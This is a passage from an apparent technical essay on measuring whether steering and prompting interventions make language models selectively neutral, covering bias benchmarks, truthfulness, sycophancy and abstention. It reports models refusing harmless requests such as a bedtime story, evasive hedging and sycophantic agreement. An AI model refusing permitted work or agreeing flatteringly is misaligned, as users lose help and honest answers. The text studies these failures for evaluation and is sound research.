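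The selectivity of −0.4 understates how well step-by-step reasoning worked in GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the model already chose "unknown" on 79% of the ambiguous questions and that share had little room to rise. The prompt raised the odds of an "unknown" answer 13-fold on those questions and about five-fold on the disambiguated ones. But it also lowered accuracy on the disambiguated questions by 18 points.

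One possible reason for the poor selectivity is that these models, which are now old, could not recognize bias reliably. When Yang and colleagues showed Llama2-7B-Chat a context, a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was biased, it usually recognized biased answers, but it also called more than 90% of the unbiased ones biased. Such a model would apply a warning about bias to nearly every question that mentions a social group.

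The model can also misjudge whether it has enough information. In *DeCAP*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2025) tested an instruction to choose "unknown" when information was insufficient. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 31.7% to 84.6%, but accuracy on unambiguous questions fell from 84.6% to 57.2%, even though the instruction did not apply to them. When asked to sort questions into ambiguous and unambiguous, Llama 3 correctly classified 94% of the ambiguous ones but only 34% of the unambiguous ones.

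Their own method judges separately whether a question is ambiguous. The model first answers with a reason, and a program measures how many words the answer and question share with the context. If the overlap is low, the program treats the question as ambiguous and adds an instruction to choose "unknown". Otherwise it adds an instruction to give the right answer. The program sorted about 88% of both kinds of question correctly. Combined with neutral guidance about the topic, this sorting raised the Llama 3 model's overall accuracy to 83.5%, compared with 70.9% for the fixed instruction.

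#### An average that rose while one category got worse

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for another prompting method, Self-Debiasing, which asks the model to explain which answer options rest on invalid assumptions before it answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three BBQ categories, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 87.7% on ambiguous questions but fell from 91.2% to 73.0% on disambiguated ones. The average of the two accuracies rose by 7.5 points, which makes the result look like a clear success.

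| Category | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 69.1 → 86.5 | 84.6 → 58.6 | 76.9 → 72.6 |
| Nationality | 33.8 → 88.7 | 96.2 → 86.8 | 65.0 → 87.7 |
| Religion | 60.7 → 88.0 | 92.7 → 73.7 | 76.7 → 80.8 |
| All three | 54.5 → 87.7 | 91.2 → 73.0 | 72.8 → 80.4 |

Most of the gain came from nationality, where the model had started with very low accuracy on ambiguous questions. The model got worse overall on gender. Lin and colleagues report accuracy instead of how often the model answered neutrally, so we can only estimate selectivity. If the model named the wrong person as often as before, selectivity was about 15 points across the three categories, with 45 for nationality, 8 for religion and −9 for gender.

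The average also assumes that half of all questions have no answer. If q is the share of such questions in actual use, the change in accuracy is

33.2 × q − 18.2 × (1 − q)

This is positive only if q is above about 35%. If a developer's users mostly supply the information needed for an answer, adopting Self-Debiasing would make the model less accurate, despite the higher average.

Lin and colleagues' own method finds neurons just before the output layer that contribute to biased answers and fixes them at a constant value. The better of its two versions on this test raised accuracy on ambiguous questions to 74.5% and lowered accuracy on disambiguated questions only to 89.0%. That is a smaller gain on the ambiguous questions but a much smaller loss on the disambiguated ones, although this version hardly changed the results on gender.

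### When "I have no comment" counts as true

The same problem affects steering for truthfulness. TruthfulQA, a common test, asks questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. The usual scoring counts "I have no comment" as true because it states nothing false, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score for truth. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a second model to judge whether each answer is informative, and its main measure combines truth and informativeness.

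They compared several steering methods. Inference-Time Intervention adds a fixed direction to selected attention heads, the components of a layer that pass information between tokens. One version of their own method, IDEEA, keeps several directions for each head and picks the one closest to the direction of the current activation. The results for Llama2 7B show why truth alone is a poor measure:

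| Method | True | Informative | Both | True among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.7% | 63.0% | 56.7% | 90% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 95.7% | 54.9% | 50.9% | 93% |
| IDEEA | 92.9% | 84.8% | 78.5% | 93% |

The last column, calculated from the others, corresponds to conditional preference. With Inference-Time Intervention, the model gave fewer informative answers, but those it gave were slightly more accurate. IDEEA scored lowest on truth but produced many more answers that were both true and informative.

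Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result of Inference-Time Intervention to a rise in refusals. But in their breakdown, refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. Uninformative answers other than refusals must therefore have risen from about 0.5% to 14.5%. These could be vague hedges or garbled text, and counting only refusals would have missed them.

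Informativeness alone doesn't show whether a model should have answered, because "I don't know" is the right response when the model can't answer correctly. To detect evasion, evaluators can use questions that the model reliably answered correctly before steering. If the steered model replies "I have no comment" to these questions, lack of knowledge is an unlikely reason.

### Agreement with correct statements

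Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Evaluators usually test a remedy by checking that the model agrees less often with users' opinions or mistakes, but a model that disagrees with everyone would also pass. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics, ranging from matters of taste to established facts. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one session and round in another. Each of the 50 statements got 20 trials. The prompt asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation, beginning with yes or no.

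Testing both a statement and its reverse changes which answers look sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed with the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both contradictory statements more than 60% of the time. Average agreement on these topics was 93%.

The steering vector was a contrastive direction from agreement to disagreement. Adding it cut agreement on the seven sycophantic topics by 89%. Agreement with correct statements of fact, which started at 96%, fell by 14% in the same comparison and by 20% in another of Buchan's summaries. The steered model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. Testing only the false statements would have missed this, because the model rejected nearly all of them even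 before steering.

The vector was therefore quite selective, but not specific to sycophancy. A random vector produced a gap of only 7 points between the two reductions, compared with 75 for the real one. The prompt also affected the result. When the prompt plainly asked the model to agree or disagree, the same vector at a lower strength reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, while with the casual prompt the loss was only 3%. Control questions asked only in the original format can therefore understate the harm.

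Buchan then examined whether the model's activations differ between sycophantic and factual agreement. For each kind, Buchan found the subspace formed by the main directions along which the activations varied. The similarity between the two subspaces was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. However, the steering vector had almost equally large components in both subspaces, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that this vector can't target only one of them.

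That conclusion needs some caution because the two groups also covered different topics. Activations about cats and coffee probably differ from those about vaccines and the moon landing, whatever kind of agreement follows. The random splits mixed the topics, so they don't control for this. Randomly assigning whole topics to each group would be a fairer comparison. The equal components also don't explain the large difference in behavior. Buchan suggests that this difference may arise as the model generates its reply, or in individual attention heads whose signals are mixed together in the full activation.

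#### A small test with no agreement controls

Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, tested sycophancy by making models choose between two ready-made replies to a user, one well reasoned and one that flatters or gives in. Steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.7% to 75.8%. Hedged sycophancy, which means picking a reply that avoids disagreement through cautious or ambiguous wording, grew from 27% to 64% of the remaining failures. These shares sound like a major shift toward evasion, but the test had only 45 items:

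| Type of reply wrongly chosen | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 4 | 7 |
| Emotionally reassuring | 7 | 2 |
| Politer in tone | 3 | 2 |
| More fluent | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

Hedged failures rose by three, while total failures fell by four. Even if the model corrected four answers and got no new ones wrong, chance would produce a result at least that one-sided about one time in eight. The model had no neutral option and did not write its own replies, so the hedging was in the replies it chose.

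Beacon also has no items on which agreeing with the user is right, so a model that always picks the less agreeable reply would do very well on it. Pandey and colleagues could check for this by adding items in which the user is correct, with one reply that confirms what the user said and one that disputes it needlessly.

### Harmless requests

For refusal, the controls are requests the model should fulfil. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward refusing harmful requests and then asked it for a short bedtime story about a friendly dragon for a six-year-old. With one of the steering vectors, the model declined on the grounds that fire-breathing creatures might not be appropriate for all young readers. It also declined to suggest pasta recipes.

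That vector came from applying Contrastive Activation Addition, a standard method, to multiple-choice questions in which only the letter of the final answer differed. The paper's own method contrasts lists of clue words, such as "sorry" and "decline" in one list and "sure" and "help" in the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each response from 0 for no refusal to 2 for a clear refusal.

| | 120 harmful requests | 100 harmless requests | Difference between the rises |
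|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | – |
| Standard vector | 1.36 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Clue-word vector | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The clue-word vector was better on both kinds of request, though it still caused some needless refusals. We can't tell how many from an average rating, because 0.28 could mean 14 clear refusals in 100 or 28 partial ones. The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings against human ratings only on a different task, steering toward particular words, and call the results on refusal preliminary.

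They found a similar problem when steering toward honesty. When a user remarked that clean drinking water is important for public health, the model steered with the standard vector replied that the link was more complicated than it appears. That reply is neutral in tone and hard to call false, but the user was right, and the unsteered model had agreed.

### Building control items

Many interventions have no benchmark with ready-made controls. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless requests and reasonable opinions for each behavior, in a style similar to the test prompts. This is a sensible start, but requests such as drafting a resignation letter are so far from harmful that only a very crude steering vector would affect them. A closer control changes only the detail that makes a neutral answer appropriate. For example, a request to evade the carbon monoxide alarm in a rental apartment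 could become a request to install one there.

For questions about evidence, evaluators can follow BBQ and write each item twice, with and without the sentence that settles the question. Both versions should have the same answer options and roughly the same length, since differences in format might otherwise change the vector's effect. Evaluators should spread the correct answers evenly over the options and groups. The correct answer should fit the stereotype in half of the items. Otherwise, an intervention could look harmful just because it made the model less stereotyped, or harmless because it made the model more stereotyped. People other than the item writers should confirm that the added sentence settles the question.

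Evaluators then need to confirm that the unsteered model can answer the controls. They can ask each one several times and keep those it usually gets right. They should measure the baseline on fresh answers, because some items will have passed by luck, and accuracy on those would fall somewhat the next time even without steering. The developers who choose the steering strength should not see these items, or they may pick a setting that happens to do well on them.

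Measuring selectivity takes more items than measuring a single rate, because selectivity is the difference between two changes and the errors in both add up. If about a fifth of the answers switch to neutral on each kind of question, 100 pairs give a margin of error of around 11 points, or more if some items resemble each other. That may be enough to detect a model that now refuses almost everything, but not one that has become moderately worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

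### Value questions with no correct answer

Selectivity in this sense does not apply to questions that have no answer key, such as whether abortion should be legal. Developers who want neutrality on certain topics can specify in advance which questions the policy covers and use questions just outside it as controls. The difference between the rise in neutral answers on the covered questions and the rise on the controls then measures how accurately the intervention follows the policy, but gives no evidence that the model has lost its lean.

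Factual questions on the same topic make good controls. A model can decline to judge whether abortion should be legal, but it should still be able to state a given country's law or what a court decided. If it starts hedging on those questions too, the intervention has probably made it avoid the topic. Requests to explain the strongest arguments on each side are also useful, because a model can fulfil them without endorsing either side.

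Buchan's paired statements help test the value question. If the user favors legal abortion in one session and opposes it in another, a model that agrees both times is following the user, and one that agrees only once probably leans toward the side it agreed with. A model that declines to take a side both times is at least consistent. But a "no" to both statements is harder to interpret. On matters of taste, steering reduced agreement with both sides, and a general push toward disagreement would do that whether or not the model had a preference.

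## Removing the neutral option, rewording it and asking why

When a steered model becomes neutral on a question, it stops naming a side, and evaluators can't tell from its answers to other questions whether it still favors one. They can learn more by changing the neutral option and asking again, as survey researchers do with split ballots and follow-up questions.

Evaluators can remove the neutral option, rename it, move it, or ask the model why it chose that option. A model that picks the same side almost every time without it may well have already leaned that way or known the answer. If the share of neutral answers changes a lot when evaluators rename or move the option, the model was partly reacting to the wording or layout. The model's stated reason could distinguish missing evidence from a lack of preference, but only if it is accurate.

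### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues tried all four changes on logic questions. Each question gives some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. They took 500 questions from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English, and 500 from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that can take up to 20 steps to solve. Every question had a definite answer, but they added "Unknown" as a third option.

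| Questions and model | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with it | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
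| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding the same option to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. (The models ran on a partner company's servers and performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.)

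The last column, calculated from the others, suggests that uncertainty played a large part in the abstentions, although Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option can trigger abstention without genuine uncertainty. When the models answered, they were right about 91% of the time, compared with 79% before the option was available, so they mostly abstained on questions they were more likely to get wrong. Accuracy across all questions fell by 19.8 points when the models abstained on 34.5% of them. If their other answers stayed the same, the models would have got only about 57% of the abstained questions right, which is not much better than guessing.

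The models also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set of questions where it was the correct answer. Since they could not choose it before, adding the option had a selectivity of 85.1 − 34.5 = 50.6 points. That is far better than most of the debiasing prompts in the previous section, but the models still abstained needlessly on many questions.

### Renaming and moving the option

Ling and colleagues next replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate", "I don't know" or an unrelated word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean"). The synonyms made no significant difference. The unrelated words changed the abstention rate by 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. One model's output included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

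This is weaker evidence than it seems that the option's meaning doesn't matter, because the instructions revealed that meaning. The FLD prompt used the phrase "true or false" when those were the only options, and "true, false, or undetermined" when there was a third, even when that option was "Cerulean". The models could have inferred that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". A cleaner test would leave "undetermined" out of the instructions and check whether the models still chose "Cerulean".

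The wording may also explain some of the difference between the logic questions and the exam questions, whose instructions stayed the same when "Unknown" was added to the list. The kind of question probably matters too. In a logic puzzle, "undetermined" is a claim about the facts, and a model that fails to find a proof can easily conclude that none exists. An exam question nearly always has an answer, so a model that fails to remember it has no reason to conclude that there isn't one.

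Models sometimes choose an added option too rarely rather than too often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) added "none of the above" to hard selection problems. None of the four models chose it when a solution existed. When no solution existed, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3% of the time.

Moving "Unknown" to the first, second or third place changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points in Ling and colleagues' experiment. Order can matter more in other tasks. In *Old Experience Helps* (2025), Linzhuo Li asked three sizes of Llama 3.1 to classify biomedical papers by their main contribution. He reassigned the letters A, B and C to different answers, changed the order of the lettered answers, or asked what the main contribution was not. Between 5% and 25% of the classifications changed, and larger models were more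 stable. Evaluators should vary the letter and the position separately, because a model may be biased toward the letter A or toward whichever answer comes first.

### Taking the option away again

To see whether the models could have answered the questions they had marked "Unknown", Ling and colleagues asked those questions again and told the models to choose true or false. The models got 66.1% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which could be chance, to 83.4%.

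This doesn't mean that the models knew 66% of the answers, because guessing also produces correct ones. Suppose the model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest. The share P that it gets right is then

P = α + (1 − α) / 2

so

α = 2P − 1

P is 66.1%, so α is about 32%. By this estimate, the models knew the answers to roughly a third of the questions they abstained on (11% of all the questions). They could not answer the other two thirds, at least on that attempt, so abstaining was reasonable.

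Ling and colleagues call 32% a lower bound, but it could be too high. A model with some evidence for one answer, but not enough to be sure, will do better than chance without knowing the answer. In the extreme case, a model with a 66% chance of being right on every question would also score 66% without knowing any of the answers. Whether it should abstain would then depend on how bad a mistake would be.

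Besides removing the neutral option, the second attempt showed the model its previous answer, asked it to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes", and told it that the question could be reasoned out. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt or the hint that an answer existed. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the question in a new session with only the neutral option removed. They could also repeat the request to pay attention with "Unknown" still available, to see how much the request helps on its own.

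### Asking the model why it abstained

Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had abstained because the question was too difficult and they had given up, or because there was insufficient information to determine an answer. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer.

The follow-up question that revealed hidden don't-knows among survey respondents doesn't work here, because the model's explanation mostly repeats its answer. "Unknown" in a logic puzzle already means that the facts don't settle the conclusion. If the model had missed a proof, it would sincerely report that there was none, as far as "sincerely" applies to a model. The follow-up's choices also left out the most likely explanation in such cases, that the model made a mistake.

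A useful control would be to ask the model why it abstained on questions that have no answer. If it cites insufficient information as often when the information is there as when it isn't, its explanation can't help an evaluator tell appropriate abstention from evasion.

Other explanations are unreliable too. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* looked at cases where a model had to choose between two social groups and said it was choosing at random. A model choosing at random should pick the same group about half the time when the order of the groups is swapped. On one test about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose the same group in both orders 89.8% of the time, which is too often to be random. Some other results were well below 50%, which isn't random either, because the model tended to pick the same position regardless of which group was there.

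### Whether the model had the answer and overrode it

Ling and colleagues argue that the models often reach the right answer and then replace it with "Unknown" at the last moment. If true, this would be direct evidence of evasion. They looked for this switch in the models' written reasoning and in the activations of a smaller model.

DeBERTa, a model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, classified each written explanation by the conclusion it supported. Adding "Unknown" seemed to change the reasoning much less than the answers. Across all the questions, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, while the share of explanations from which DeBERTa could not recover the right answer rose from 34.4% to 37.0%.

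The results are much weaker for the questions on which the models abstained. DeBERTa judged that 40.6% of those explanations supported the right answer, 37.4% the opposite answer and 22.1% neither. Among explanations that supported a side, 52% supported the right one, which is indistinguishable from an even split. So, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, the explanations alone don't show that the models retained the answer.

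The paper's two example abstentions also look more like failed proofs than last-minute changes of answer. In the FLD example, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from the facts. Without "Unknown" as an option, it found a chain of five facts that proves the statement. With "Unknown" as an option, it failed to derive one of the links, concluded that the proof could not be completed, and so answered "Unknown".

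The FOLIO example asks whether Jack is an iPhone. The facts imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, but not both, so the answer is false. GPT-5.4-nano noted that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues read this as a correct rejection followed by an abstention, but rejecting the claim requires showing that Jack can't be an iPhone, which the model never did.

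These examples suggest that the option has a different kind of effect, changing how long the model keeps looking for a proof. That could still be a problem, since the model found the proof when it had to choose.

To study the activations, Ling and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier layers to show which words are most likely at each layer. They compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with and without the extra option. The probability of "Unknown", relative to the other two answers, rose sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers. At the final layer, its odds rose about 120,000-fold in the instruction-tuned version, 220-fold in the base version and less than two-fold in a version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

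These ratios exaggerate the effect because the comparison prompt never mentioned "Unknown", so its odds started tiny. Any newly listed answer might show a similar rise. More importantly, the measurement doesn't show whether the middle layers contained the right answer. Ling and colleagues say they inferred this indirectly and that it still needs to be tested directly.

#### Training, size and difficulty

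Their evidence about instruction tuning is stronger. In the two smallest of four Gemma 4 models, tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. On FLD, each point gained in accuracy came with roughly one point of extra abstention. In the two largest, tuning still improved accuracy, but the extra abstention mostly disappeared.

Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for abstaining whether a question has no answer or is merely hard for it. This fits the results, but the researchers didn't vary the training data to test it.

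The models also abstained more on puzzles that took more steps to solve (a rank correlation of 0.32). Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because some models still abstained on more than 20% of puzzles with one to three steps. Adding a neutral option can greatly increase abstention even without steering, so evaluators must compare a steered model with an unsteered one that has the same options.

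### What a forced choice hides

Questions about values have no answer key that would show whether a neutral answer was warranted. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models' preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They first asked the models which of two values should generally take priority, and allowed them to weight the two equally or say "it depends". The models chose one of these neutral options between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

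A protocol that offered only the two values would have recorded a preference in every case. Mahajan and colleagues also had the models give their most likely answer each time, so a model that favored privacy over respect by 51% to 49% would give the same answer as one that favored it by 99% to 1%.

They then compared these stated preferences with choices in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action served some values at the expense of others. This gave them an outside criterion, like the spending figures that Malhotra and colleagues used. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between stated preferences and dilemma choices was about 0.2 when both tasks offered only two options. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in stating its preferences but still had to choose in the dilemmas. The correlation also rose markedly across the other models.

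The most natural explanation is that many of the forced preferences were noise that the neutral options removed. This resembles Elkjær and Wlezien's finding that a "don't know" option mostly removes guesses from people who know little about an issue. But the improved correlation doesn't establish that every neutral answer was genuine, because it summarizes a whole ranking and can improve even if some real preferences disappear.

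When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings, which left too few choices to rank the values reliably. So the low correlation is poor evidence that the models behave inconsistently with their stated values.

"It depends" also means different things in the two tasks. It may be the best answer when someone asks whether privacy or truthfulness matters more in general. A detailed dilemma gives much of the information the answer depends on, so "it depends" is more likely to be evasive. Mahajan and colleagues combined "it depends" and "cannot decide" in one option, which makes those two responses harder to tell apart.

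### When a role removes the neutral answers

A prompt can also nearly eliminate neutral answers without removing the neutral option. Bućan and colleagues found that the share of neutral answers to political statements fell from 37.9% to 1.9% when they told seven models to play a radical economic leftist. With the most extreme authoritarian and libertarian roles, it fell below 1%. It might look as if the roles brought out opinions the models had been withholding.

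The assigned roles moved the answers in opposite directions, which makes that interpretation hard to defend. Each role was a description of 70 to 250 words that told the model what it believed. On a scale of government from 0 for authority to 100 for liberty, the models averaged about 56 without a role, about 6 with the authoritarian role and about 85 with the libertarian role. The scores with the two roles can't both reflect the model's own view. Across the experiment, the assigned role explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models explained less than 3%.

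Bućan and colleagues tested whether a long prompt alone would have this effect. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a description of similar length without political content, and its position moved by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four extreme roles, so most of the movement came from the content of the role.

One could instead look for a political lean by comparing how readily a model adopts each role. The models started on the left, so they had less far to go when they played an economic left-winger than a right-winger. They moved 37.8 points in the left-wing role and 52.0 in the right-wing one, but they ended up closer to the left-wing extreme than to the right-wing one. The larger shift therefore doesn't show that they adopted the right-wing role more readily.

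A better test for a lean would be a prompt that asks the model to pick a side without saying which, such as "choose the side you find more convincing, even if only slightly". If the neutral answers disappear and the model picks the same side under several such prompts, that would be better evidence of a lean.

### Whether forcing a choice uncovers a preference or creates one

Some preferences remain when a neutral option is added. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of sources and ranked the sources by which one each model believed. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking. A preference that appears with and without that option is unlikely to come only from the forced choice.

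*To Compare, or Not to Compare* concludes that models' preferences stay much the same when they can choose "Prefer not to answer". But in its gender results, which cover ten models on five tests, the measured preference changed by at least five percentage points in 23 of the 50 cases.

The changes are clearest on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the models chose the new option between 80.5% and 99.7% of the time. In nine of the ten models, the remaining answers leaned less toward the stereotype than those they gave when they had to choose. In Qwen3.6-35B, for example, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers fell from 34.2 to 5.4 percentage points. The models may decline mostly where they lean, or having to choose may produce part of the lean. The two sets of totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

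Having to compare two groups may itself create a difference. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Llama 3.1 70B favored women by 77 percentage points when asked which of two people should receive an advantage. The gap was close to zero when the model was asked a yes-or-no question about whether one particular person should receive it. The model might rate a man and a woman equally but reliably pick the woman when it has to break the tie. This matters if someone uses the model to choose between job applicants, but reporting the 77-point gap as a measure of how it rates men and women in general would be misleading.

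Forced choices can also depend on details that ought to be irrelevant. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked five models to choose on behalf of an imaginary user. In one example, the user could have a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. The prompt said that the user had no color preference, but it described the user as liking risk in one version and avoiding it in another. Ren and colleagues measured how much this changed the choice:

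sensitivity = |share choosing tangerine if the user likes risk − share choosing it if the user avoids risk|

If the shares were 70% and 40%, the sensitivity would be 0.30. A user without a color preference doesn't have to choose each case half the time, but their choice shouldn't depend on their attitude to investments. The sensitivity exceeded 0.15 in 37.7% to 76.3% of the 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. The models often correctly reported that the user had no preference but still made choices that depended on the irrelevant trait.

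An evaluator who saw only the version with the risk-loving user might conclude that the model favors vivid colors. The experiment concerns imaginary users, but the same mistake is possible when evaluating the model's own leanings. Adding an option for indifference didn't reliably help. It either left the sensitivity high or, in one model, also removed most of the risk description's effect on choices about risk.

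The order of the options and the language of the question can also affect a model's answers. As with the Political Compass Test, averaging over both orders can hide a bias towards the first option, so evaluators should also report the results for each order. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 forced-choice dilemmas from Korean into English changed the probability of a given choice by about 20 percentage points on average and reversed two to six choices in each of eight models. *GYROval* (2026), citing the survey literature, notes that forced-choice questions "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

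Forcing a choice shows how a model behaves when it can't decline. If the model keeps making the same choice when the order of the options, the wording and irrelevant details change, that is evidence of a lean, though the lean may only affect direct comparisons. If its choice varies with these changes, that is evidence that it had no stable preference.

#### A separate option not to answer

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, argue that a middle option is no substitute for an explicit option not to answer. The middle option already means several things to people, and using it for refusals too would make it even harder to interpret.

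They let models respond freely to 105 political statements and had another model sort the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". Their statistical model treats avoidance and political lean separately. The probability that a model avoids statement i has the standard form

P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid, bᵢ is the value of θ at which the model avoids statement i half the time, and aᵢ is how sharply statement i separates models that avoid from models that don't. A second calculation estimates political lean from the remaining answers. This method still separates answer rate from conditional preference, but it also accounts for statements that nearly every model avoids.

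ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 92.55% of the statements and Llama 3.2 1B avoided 55.02%. Versions trained to be liberal or conservative avoided only 0.42% to 12.56%. Both original models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less biased than earlier studies suggested, but avoidance alone doesn't show that. They also sorted replies only as agreement, disagreement or avoidance, with no category for a considered middle position, so their method can't distinguish a reply that weighs both sides and endorses a compromise from a refusal. Offering both a midpoint and "I choose not to answer" would be better. The model's choice between them is still a kind of self-report and needs checking, but the two kinds of reply would be recorded separately.

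### A protocol for steered models

Evaluators can apply these tests to an intervention by asking every question under four conditions, each with steering off and on, for a total of eight versions.

| Neutral option | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Present, in its usual wording | How much steering raises the share of neutral answers |
| Absent | Which side the model takes when it has to choose |
| Renamed | Whether the rise depends on particular words |
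| Moved | Whether the rise depends on position |

Each version should run in a new session, with only the option changed. If the instructions mention an undetermined answer, they should do so in every version or in none. Rewording the option is particularly useful for testing steering because a vector might raise the probability of a phrase such as "cannot be determined" without making the model more cautious. If so, the rise in neutral answers should shrink when the option becomes "neither" or "not enough information". The order of the two sides should also vary within every condition.

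The most important comparison uses the questions on which steering changed the model's answer from taking a side to neutral. Evaluators can note which side the unsteered model favored on each question, then remove the neutral option and count how often each version of the model picks that side. They need to collect new answers from the unsteered model, as with the control items in the previous section.

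Suppose the unsteered model picks its original side 80% of the time in both orders. The steered model might then produce any of these results:

| Original side listed first | Original side listed second | Average | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 79% | 80% | The lean remains, and steering mainly stopped the model from expressing it |
| 52% | 48% | 50% | The lean has disappeared in forced choices, or steering has damaged the model |
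| 100% | 0% | 50% | The model picks by position, so its preference is unknown |

In the 80% case, the neutral answers are evasive unless the evidence leaves the question open, as in an ambiguous BBQ question. In the 52% and 48% case, factual questions in the same two-option format can help rule out damage. If they have an answer key, evaluators can also use 2P − 1 to estimate how many the steered model answered correctly without guessing, and compare this with the unsteered model's estimate on the same questions.

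Evaluators need many questions to detect small differences. To test whether steering changes the effect of removing the neutral option, they have to compare four percentages, from the steered and unsteered model with and without that option. With 400 separate questions in each condition, the 95% margin of error for this comparison can reach about 10 percentage points. Asking the same questions in every condition usually narrows it.

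A model can also keep giving neutral answers after the neutral option is removed, by refusing or by writing that it can't choose. Evaluators should count these replies separately and not repeat the question until the model chooses, because the repeated pressure may itself produce the choice. If the model doesn't choose, or its forced choices vary with the wording, evaluators need evidence from its activations or from tasks that don't ask it to take a side.

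## Looking for the preference inside the model and in other tasks

A steered model may still have a preference even if it answers neutrally however the question is worded. Evaluators can look for the preference in the model's activations, or in tasks that don't involve asking the model for its view. Reading activations requires running the model directly, so outside evaluators need an open model or the developer's help.

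### What a changed preference would look like

Suppose a vector applied at layer 15 makes a model give neutral answers about abortion. The model's internal preference has changed if the later layers contain no trace of its old lean, or if a trace remains but no longer affects what the model writes. The model has kept its preference if the later layers still contain the lean and it would determine the model's answer if the model were forced to pick a side, but something near the output makes the model answer neutrally.

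The log-probabilities of the options that the model did not choose give an early clue about whether steering has changed its preference. Suppose the log-probabilities of "left", "right" and "neutral" are −1, −3 and −4 before steering, and −2, −4 and −0.2 after it. The model now answers "neutral", but "left" is still ahead of "right" by 2, so its relative preference between them has not changed.

The question about religious extremism described earlier gave a different result. In Li and colleagues' scores, the Muslim friend was 2.59 ahead of the Buddhist friend before steering and 2.47 behind after it. The vector therefore reversed the order of the two people as well as promoting the neutral option, though this is only one question from a badly damaged model. The vector raised the neutral option's score at every layer they tried, but lowered the non-stereotyped person's score only at layer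 18, the one they used in their main experiments.

Option scores can't show whether the model's middle layers still encode the old preference. Ling and colleagues' evidence for late overrides has a similar gap.

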